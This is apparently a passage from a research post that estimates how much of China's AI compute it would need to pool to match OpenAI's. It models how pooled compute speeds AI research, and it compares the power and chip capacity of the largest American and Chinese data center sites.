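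Existing uses of compute also limit how much a country can pool. Pooling 61 percent of the stock would leave 39 percent for recommending videos, running surveillance systems and serving businesses, while pooling 93 percent would leave only 7 percent. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate puts business use of AI models through APIs in China at about 40 percent of the American level. At that level, it is the largest single category of inference in the estimate. Corvino is unsure how much compute is needed for recommendations and surveillance.

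OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e include the chips that serve its customers. A Chinese project that took over a company's chatbot along with its chips could likewise count the chips that serve the chatbot's users. Chips that run video recommendations would add nothing to the project until someone reassigned them.

A Chinese project devoted entirely to research would only need to match OpenAI's research compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute, or roughly 0.85 million H100e, for research and development in 2025. China could match that with 30 percent of its 2.8 million H100e, or 47 percent of the chips located in China. In principle, ByteDance alone might have had nearly enough if it had used all its chips for research. Whether this 30 percent or the 61 percent needed to match all of OpenAI's compute is more relevant depends on what OpenAI would do in a close race. It could move chips from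 customers to research and would lose revenue by doing so, but Chinese developers have less revenue to lose. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Of these deductions, China has the least control over the loss of rented chips, because the United States can impose it. Losing them would raise the break-even share from 61 to 93 percent, about twice the effect of the software discount. China would also lose some of the best hardware, since the rented clusters in Southeast Asia contain leading Nvidia chips. If the software discount also applied, China could not match OpenAI even by pooling all its remaining compute.

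### The same calculation for the end of 2026

No one has published a count of either side's compute for the end of 2026, so the inputs are forecasts. Third parties expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by then. Epoch AI estimates that this would mean about four times as many H100e as a year earlier, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending on compute also implies roughly a fourfold increase, since chips have been getting about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e. Anthropic may not be far behind, since its compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

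China's stock has grown more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Rented compute seems to have stayed at around a million H100e, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate of about 300,000 H100e and the other Chinese chipmakers doubled their cumulative output, adding 200,000, these figures give China about 4.2 million H100e.

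Legal imports could add to that. The United States began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so these exports could supply more compute than Huawei's whole output for the year. China would have 5.2 million H100e if all the chips arrived, but it is unclear how many have.

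The break-even share is then 7 ÷ 4.2, or 167 percent, without the H200s, and 135 percent with them. Deducting the rented chips raises these to 219 and 167 percent. If OpenAI only tripled its compute, in line with the world's growth in 2025, it would have 5.2 million H100e, and China would need to pool all its compute, including a million H200s and its rented chips, to match it.

A calculation from world totals gives China a slightly lower break-even share, but it is still 113 percent. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million a year later. If a tenth of that is in China, as the customs data suggest for chips sold since 2022, the country has 5.2 million H100e at home and 6.2 million with the rented chips. A tenth is probably too high for the latest chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*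 (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72 percent since 2022. China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies on slower chips.

The break-even share rises whenever the leader's compute grows faster than the poorer country's. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled smoothly over 2026 while China's grew by half, from 2.8 to 4.2 million H100e, the share passed 100 percent around the middle of the year. Until then, China could on paper have overtaken OpenAI by pooling nearly all of its compute, but since then even pooling all of it would probably not be enough. The date would be later if OpenAI's new data centers opened late, and earlier if much of China's compute is hard to use.

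China's own production seems unlikely to reverse this soon. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Imports and rentals could change this much faster. The forecast reported by ServerNews had Chinese companies renting 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, but it predates the new American restrictions in November.

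Pooling could still help China well below the break-even point. If its largest project has 15 percent of a 4.2 million stock, OpenAI leads it by about 11 to 1. Pooling half of the stock would cut the lead to 3.3 to 1.

### If the richer country pools too

The calculation so far holds the largest American project's compute fixed while China pools its own, but the United States could respond by pooling too. The next table treats this as a game in which each country either leaves its compute divided or puts all of it into one project. It uses end-2025 figures: a working American stock of 11.5 million H100e with a largest project of 1.7 million, and a Chinese stock of 2.8 million with a largest project of about 0.4 million. Each cell gives the ratio of the largest American project to the largest Chinese one.

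| | China divided | China pooled |
|---|---|---|
| **United States divided** | 4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| **United States pooled** | 27 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If only China pools, it moves from far behind to well ahead. If both countries pool fully, the ratio returns to 4 to 1, the ratio between their national stocks, whatever the leaders' shares were before. The ratio is also about 4 to 1 when neither pools, but only because the leaders' shares happen to be about the same, at 15 percent.

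A government that cared only about this ratio would do better to pool its compute whether or not the other did. Both would therefore pool, and with these figures neither would gain a relative advantage. Both would also face the drawbacks of pooling, including lost revenue and less competition between developers. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it. Here, though, each country would also end up with a project about seven times larger than before. A government might welcome that if it expected great benefits from faster AI progress, but would not if it feared a rushed takeoff.

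Real governments don't choose simultaneously or pool everything, and the richer country can respond more easily. China would have to pool all of its compute to reach 2.8 million H100e, which the United States could match with 24 percent of its stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, so combining their compute would have been enough in principle.

The poorer country's gain therefore lasts only until its rival pools its own compute. If pooling gave China a 1.6 to 1 advantage for three months before the United States did the same, the advantage would matter little at AI's present rate of progress, but it could matter a great deal in the middle of a takeoff. The poorer country thus has a reason to prepare quietly and pool late, when its rival has little time to respond. The richer country has a reason to arrange its response in advance, even if it would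 rather keep its companies separate.

### When to use the total and when to use the largest project

One reason to keep counting a country's total compute is that it measures how much the country could pool in response to a rival's largest project. The country's own largest project measures only what it can do before it responds.

Totals are also better for questions about AI use across the whole economy, in hospitals, factories and software companies, because it matters little how many firms own the chips. Ten firms with 100,000 H100e each can serve about as many customers as one firm with a million. But the H100e is an imperfect unit for this purpose. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its rated compute grew only 2.6 times.

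The largest project is the better measure when one team must do the work and keeps the results to itself. That would be true of a race to automate AI research if each developer guarded its methods well, but today developers guard them badly. The AI Futures Project observes that companies constantly learn from each other's models and publications and hire away each other's researchers, which helps explain why the big developers in both countries are within about a year of one another. If American developers learn from each other faster than Chinese developers learn from them, experiments at Anthropic and Google also help OpenAI, and the relevant American figure lies between the compute of the largest project and the national total. Tighter security at American companies would slow leaks to China, but it would also bring that figure closer to the compute of a single company.

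## What concentration buys a project before and during automated research

Pooling gives a project more chips, but a project with twice the chips won't necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Researchers still have to think of experiments worth running, and some results take weeks to arrive. A merger also closes down rivals whose findings the project might have learned from.

### The return to extra compute

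A simple model makes the pace of research proportional to compute raised to some power a:

pace of research ∝ compute^a

If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace of research, and if a is 0, extra compute doesn't change it. If China's largest project grew from 15 percent of the national stock to two thirds, the share in the AI Futures Project's example, it would have about 4.5 times as much compute. Research would then go 1.8 times as fast if a is 0.4 and 3.3 times as fast if a is 0.8, though both values of a are only illustrations.

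Published estimates of a are mostly informed guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on the effects of one of Anthropic's models, puts the pace of algorithmic progress (finding better ways to build and train models) at

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labor means how fast the staff work. By this formula, 4.5 times the compute roughly doubles the pace. The essay also treats compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, and those would give 1.6 and 2.9 times. Redwood Research trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

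Company budgets suggest a higher value. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, and the two exponents sum to 1, the share it spends on compute equals a. The AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor, which would make a about 0.86. But only about half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, and counting just that half lowers a to 0.75. Even this is probably too high, because the best researchers are scarce and OpenAI may be unable to hire as many as it wants.

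Redwood Research credits algorithms with about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest. Pooling also lets a project enlarge its training runs once, after which they would grow no faster than before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, says that compute is tripling every year, so a 4.5-fold increase is worth about sixteen months of growth. Extra research compute speeds up progress for longer, although a project that works twice as fast also uses up the easier improvements sooner.

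### When AI does the research

A fixed exponent is a reasonable approximation while labor and compute change by modest amounts. Automated AI research could multiply research labor a thousand times or more. For changes of that size, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which lets the return to compute depend on how much labor there is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI developers:

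research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough careful thought can replace most experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like trucks and drivers, and a shortage of chips soon limits what extra labor can add. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the same form as Redwood Research's.

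If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and the labor term shrinks toward zero as AI labor becomes abundant. Research effort then becomes proportional to compute, so a approaches 1. If the inputs are substitutes, the labor term grows much larger than the compute term, and a approaches 0. The table shows how much a project gains from 4.5 times the compute when γ is one half and today's compute and labor both equal 1.

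| Elasticity σ | Gain with today's labor | Gain with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (complements) | 1.9 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.83 (weak complements) | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 2.5 times | 1.04 times |

With today's labor, the gain from pooling depends little on σ, but with abundant AI labor, σ determines whether pooling quadruples the pace of research or barely changes it.

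Because AI labor and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips also limits what AI labor can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with a σ of 0.83, even unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about 32 times faster. With a σ of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times. The limit rises in proportion to compute, so a project with 4.5 times the chips could in principle reach 144 times today's pace instead of 32.

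The AI Futures Project's estimate lies between these cases. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times faster. If the exponents on labor and compute sum to 1, those figures imply exponents of about 0.47 for labor and 0.53 for compute. Pooling 4.5 times as many chips would then speed research up 2.2 times. The exponent on compute would be higher if the researchers' higher quality counted as extra labor.

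The estimate rests heavily on the modelers' judgment, and the group has since revised its approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the older model did, largely because the older model's estimate of the speedup from AI before that point was too high. In the newer model, compute for experiments still limits progress after AI takes over the coding. The fastest takeoffs come from better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because it yields more progress per experiment. A project with fewer chips could therefore stay ahead if its AI researchers had better taste, at least until its rival's taste caught up.

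### AI researchers also need chips

AI researchers run on chips, so a project's AI labor depends on its compute, which the right-hand column of the table does not account for. In Whitfill and Wu's model, labor is the human staff plus the number of AI copies that the project's inference compute can run. A project with 4.5 times the chips can run 4.5 times as many experiments and AI researchers. Once AI does nearly all the work, both inputs grow 4.5 times, and so does research effort, whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

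High substitutability is therefore a weaker argument against pooling than the last row of the table suggests. It would let a project with few chips make rapid progress, but a project with many chips would progress faster because it could use them to run more AI researchers.

Progress may still rise by a smaller factor than research effort. Whitfill and Wu raise research effort to a power λ of at most 1, because researchers working at the same time may slow one another down or make the same discovery twice. With an illustrative λ of 0.7, 4.5 times the effort makes progress 2.9 times as fast. In a fully automated project, the return to compute, a, equals λ.

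The need for human researchers could limit the gain from pooling compute until AI learns to do their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do at first, and more chips don't supply more humans to do them. The model covers only AI's ability to replace human thought and leaves out shortages of chips for experiments.

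### The evidence on chips and researchers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The strength of that response gives a σ of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers close substitutes.

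A different version of the model gives the opposite answer. Its input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The resulting σ is −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

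The data can't settle which version is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. That estimate also contains no independent information about research compute, because the assumed ratio makes research compute a fixed multiple of another variable in the equation.

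The disagreement depends on whether developers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. Forethought argues that they often can. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. More efficient algorithms also let a project run more experiments on the same chips.

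Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, because lower values imply implausibly low limits on the speed of progress. That judgment comes partly from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note. For σ in this range, the table shows a gain from pooling of 2.1 to 3.2 times when labor is abundant.

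METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

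This is some evidence against a very low σ, since AI labor seems to have sped up research without running into a shortage of chips. But Anthropic's research compute may have grown at the same time, as Tadepalli argues it would have, and if so, we can learn little from the episode about what extra labor could do alone. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

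### The case for several projects

A large project may progress faster than each of its smaller rivals and still discover less than all of them together. If companies learn from each other's findings, a project benefits from research done on chips it doesn't control, and it loses that benefit when it absorbs the companies that own those chips.

A rough calculation shows how much leakage would make pooling pointless. Suppose a project's rivals have 3.5 times its compute in total, and each is as productive per chip as the project. Let u be the fraction of their findings that reach the project and are new to it. Before a merger, the project advances at 1 + 3.5u times its solo pace, meaning its pace without any of the rivals' findings. If it takes over the rivals' chips but not their researchers, Redwood Research's formula gives it twice its solo pace, so the merger helps only if u is below about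 28 percent. If it also takes over the researchers and λ is 0.7, it reaches 2.9 times its solo pace, and the merger helps if u is below about 53 percent.

Nobody has measured u. The AI Futures Project observes that the big developers are all within about a year of one another, which suggests that a good deal of what each one learns reaches the others. But Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it has useful findings its rivals lack.

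Independent companies are also likely to try more approaches. Forethought notes that there may be many routes to better AI and that only one has to work. The managers of a single project might put most of its chips into the wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index against 137 for GPT-4.5. A project that relied only on pretraining would have missed the larger gain. OpenAI built both models, however, so a single organization can pursue more than one approach if its managers choose to.

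A merged project might also be badly run. Its managers would have to combine teams with different tools and loyalties, and a government might impose heavy security. The AI Futures Project expects many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, losing the best people could cancel the benefit of 4.5 times the chips. A merger that moved chips from weak teams to a strong one would instead add to that benefit.

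More chips let a project run more experiments at once, but an experiment whose design depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it. If such waiting takes up a third of the research cycle, adding chips can't make the cycle more than three times as fast. Redwood Research similarly argues that making all staff work several times as fast is worth much more than hiring several times as many people.

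### What a merger saves

Against these losses, a merged project can avoid duplicating work. The clearest example is the final training run, since every frontier developer trains its own models. But Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax put final runs at only 10 to 23 percent of research and development spending. If five equal companies each spend a tenth of their research compute on final runs and replace the five runs with one of the same size, they save four fifths of that tenth, or 8 percent of their combined research compute.

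Most of the possible savings are in the experiments, failed runs and data generation that make up the rest. If a third of that work repeats what a rival has done, avoiding it would free another 30 percent. The overlap could be much larger or smaller, because companies keep their failed experiments secret and outsiders can't tell how often they repeat each other's mistakes. Some repetition is also useful, since a second laboratory can expose an error in the first one's results.

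The savings could grow as AI takes over research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use about 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating artificial training data and 20 percent for training, with most of the rest serving customers. Five such companies could in principle share one data set and one final training run, saving 32 percent of their combined compute. The forecast depends on the scenario's rapid progress, and to save this much the companies would have to give up the variety that comes from training on different data.

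None of these savings comes close to a 4.5-fold increase in compute. If five equal companies already shared everything they learned, merging them would mainly save duplicated work, and bad management could easily waste more than the merger saved. The gain is larger if the project learned little from the other companies before absorbing them. It should also grow during automated research, because each added chip can run AI researchers and because companies would have more reason to guard their findings.

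China may have less to lose from a merger than the United States. A merged Chinese project would lose what Chinese developers learn from one another, but it could still learn from American companies, which are ahead and hold most of the compute. A merged American project would lose the findings of its strongest competitors. But a government that cares mainly about its lead might accept slower progress if tighter security kept its discoveries from a rival.

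### The largest run or total research compute

Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models at under 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the size of a developer's largest training run is a poor guide to the developer's strength. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if developers use compute mainly to discover the methods that keep training runs small.

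Anthropic had far more compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. The 1.19 million H100e it used at the end of 2025 could have completed one in a little over three days at 30 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, if all the chips could have worked on the same run. A project with 400,000 H100e, the rough estimate for China's largest at that date, would have needed about ten days. The two projects would have been almost level if the ability to complete such a run were what mattered, although Anthropic had about three times as much total compute.

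Anthropic also treats the size of a training run as an unreliable guide to capability in its policy advice. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, relays remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish also expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

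However, Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and the exceptions could be the most capable ones. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 made each unit of compute about three times as effective. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train would now take 10^26. A developer finds such methods by running experiments, and they then improve every later training run as much as tripling its training chips would.

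Total research compute is therefore the better measure, if it includes the chips that run AI researchers and excludes those that serve customers. The size of the largest training run still matters as a minimum that a project must be able to reach. Nesov expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The project with 400,000 H100e would need all its chips for nearly five months to complete a run of that size, leaving none for experiments. Anthropic could complete it in about seven weeks with the compute it had at the end of 2025, and much faster with what it has added since.

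A government could pool compute without putting all of it in one place, because most experiments are much smaller than a final training run and could use chips wherever they already are. The project would still need enough well-connected chips to train its largest model.

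## How much compute one site can hold

The simplest way to give a large training run well-connected chips is to put them all on one campus, and the number that fits depends mostly on power. A campus with a million H100e needs roughly a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, about the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

### From power to compute

Operators either take electricity from the grid or generate it themselves. Grid power arrives on a high-voltage line at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for the buildings. Operators who generate their own power usually use gas turbines, often with batteries to keep the supply steady. The chips turn almost all of their power into heat, so the campus also needs chillers, cooling towers or large fans to remove it. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains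 that a site's visible cooling units are often the best evidence of its power.

IT power is the power capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI, so a "one-gigawatt" campus holds considerably fewer chips if the gigawatt covers the whole facility than if it counts only IT power.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, offers a good example because the company disclosed its chip counts. The first cluster there had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, each rated at a little over 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cluster's IT power at 239 megawatts (MW). The conversion is then:

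110,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip = 278,000 H100e

278,000 H100e ÷ 0.239 GW = 1.16 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power

If overheads take another 40 percent, a gigawatt of total power supports only 0.83 million H100e.

The ratio depends heavily on the chips. The table gives it for seven sites, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. The estimates are all from October or November 2026 except Zhangbei's, which is from July.

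| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (US) | Google TPUv7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1.40 million |
| Stargate Abilene (US) | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Colossus 2 (US) | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle (US) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Bayin Ulanqab (China) | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 0.56 million |
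| Horinger (China) | Huawei 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 0.48 million |
| Zhangbei (China) | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 0.19 million |

About one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so small differences in the last column mean little. But Nvidia's and Google's current chips clearly deliver at least twice as much rated speed per gigawatt as Huawei's. New Carlisle has more power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less compute, so even within the United States, a site with more power doesn't always have more compute.

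### The largest sites since 2024

The largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power has doubled only every ten months. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
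| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The growth rate comes from ten observations, each uncertain by perhaps 30 percent in size and three months in date. When Epoch AI varied the data to reflect this uncertainty, estimated growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, with a best estimate of 3.3.

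The last two rows date from after Epoch AI fitted the trend, so they can be used to test it. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July. It seems to have reached that level by mid-June, and it grew by another third in the autumn. Extending the trend line to late November gives about 1.4 million, very close to the actual figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had also forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026.

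Other sites have a more mixed record of meeting projections. Stargate Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, reached a million H100e at the start of November, as projected. New Carlisle, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, reached 818,000 about four months late. Meta's Prometheus had 770,000 in November, although the June projection was a million by October.

Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, and Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of that year. Epoch AI's June projections then had three sites setting records: Google's Goodnight campus with 2.0 million in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At the end of October 2026, its *AI data centers updates* lowered the Cedar Rapids projection to under 2.3 million. A range of 2 to 3.7 million for the largest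 site at the start of 2028 still looks reasonable, but the top of that range now depends on Hyperion alone. The seven-month trend would give about 5 million by then.

### How projects spread over several campuses

Even the largest site holds less than half of its main user's compute. The next table shows each leading American developer's total compute at the end of 2025 and, for about the same time, the compute of the largest site that Epoch AI's data link to the developer or its parent company.

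| Developer | Total H100e | Largest site | H100e at that site | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany | 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Temple | 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Colossus 1 or 2 | 280,000 | 45% |

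Some of these shares are too high because the developer is not the site's only user. Microsoft also uses Fairwater Atlanta, and Google's laboratory may share New Albany with other users. Google's compute is the most spread out, across more than a dozen campuses in Epoch AI's data. Developers' compute seems to have remained spread across sites in 2026. If OpenAI now has about 7 million H100e, as its spending plans implied, Stargate Abilene accounts for about 15 percent of them.

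SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor now share Colossus 2, the largest site. If one developer had the whole site, it could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size Nesov expects for Anthropic's next model, in about 40 days at 30 percent utilization. One site can therefore still hold enough compute to train the models that American developers are thought to be planning. A developer that needed more for one run would have to link campuses, which is still uncommon.

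### China's largest sites

Huawei's Horinger campus is the Chinese site that outsiders have studied most closely. Cottier used satellite images to estimate that four of its buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Other buildings in the north of the campus look nearly identical but have too few cooling towers to house powerful AI chips. Water vapor above one building and blurred, colored fan blades on others indicate that three of the four were running. They probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100e (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000).

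That was 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity before the American site grew in the autumn, and it is now 5 to 6 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will raise the total to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and that a fifth will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. By then the largest American site may be more than 15 times as large.

A few Chinese sites are about the same size or slightly larger. Epoch AI projects that one of them, the Bayin Ulanqab campus that ByteDance may use, will reach 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, has as much IT power as Horinger but only 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). It probably runs on H20s, so the H100e figure understates how well it can serve models. Epoch AI's earlier data put Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e, four times as many, which shows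 how much an estimate for a Chinese site can depend on a guess about its chips.

Horinger would be big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is larger than most of Anthropic's runs in 2026. The run would take about seven weeks at 30 percent utilization, or four and a half months if Huawei's chips do only 35 percent of their rated training work. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would take two years even if the chips performed as rated. Pooling all of China's chips under one owner wouldn't shorten these runs unless the owner also moved the chips to one site or linked the sites.

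### Why spare electricity doesn't replace chips

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment). Yew and Wen (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*) suggest that this growth in electricity generation could help China narrow the AI gap with the United States.

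The best argument for that view is that cheap power makes inefficient chips usable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that a company with plenty of electricity can sensibly accept a higher power bill and connect more chips into one system. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rival system. It is faster but draws 559 kilowatts instead of 145, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* calculates that it does 2.3 times less work per watt.

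Power can make up for that inefficiency, but the design also uses more than five times as many chips, and China doesn't have enough chips. At Horinger's power per H100e, the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need less than 2 GW of IT power. Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e would need about 19 GW at Colossus 2's power per H100e. If China doubled its chip supply, it would therefore need only another gigawatt or two, but without more chips, even twice the electricity would add almost nothing to its compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

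Chip factories and memory are the tighter constraints. The most advanced stable production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at over 93 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. By August, Horinger alone had used 11 percent of all 910Cs sold.

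At Horinger's power draw per chip, a full gigawatt campus in China would take about 650,000 910Cs, over two thirds of the number Huawei had sold by March 2026. Z.ai's new campus will probably have buildings and power for a gigawatt well before it has the chips to use them. DeepSeek's planned 1 GW site faces the same problem. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* observes that Huawei could not supply the site from existing inventory.

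Chip imports would change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the largest data centers in the world. Three million H200s would need about 4 GW if their servers draw as much power as H100 servers. China could probably supply that power far more easily than it could make the chips, so its electricity is an advantage, but it can use that advantage only if it gets the chips.

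### What slows down a campus

In the United States, by contrast, developers generally find it easier to buy chips than to power them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American data center takes about 24 months to go from project approval to its first running chips. They estimate 42 months for Germany and 22 for the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries they compared. A year's delay costs a 100 MW American site about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

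Grid connections cause much of the wait. A new American power source took five years on average to connect in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Operators and regulators must study how each large addition affects the grid, and the queue is long. Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers, which manufacturers build to order, take over two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five. A campus far from a city may also need a new transmission line, and the United States built about 700 miles of transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year in the preceding five years.

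Developers can save a year or more by generating their own power, but gas turbines have become hard to buy too. A large one takes two or three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Turbines also emit nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which can turn residents and regulators against a project. SpaceX put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

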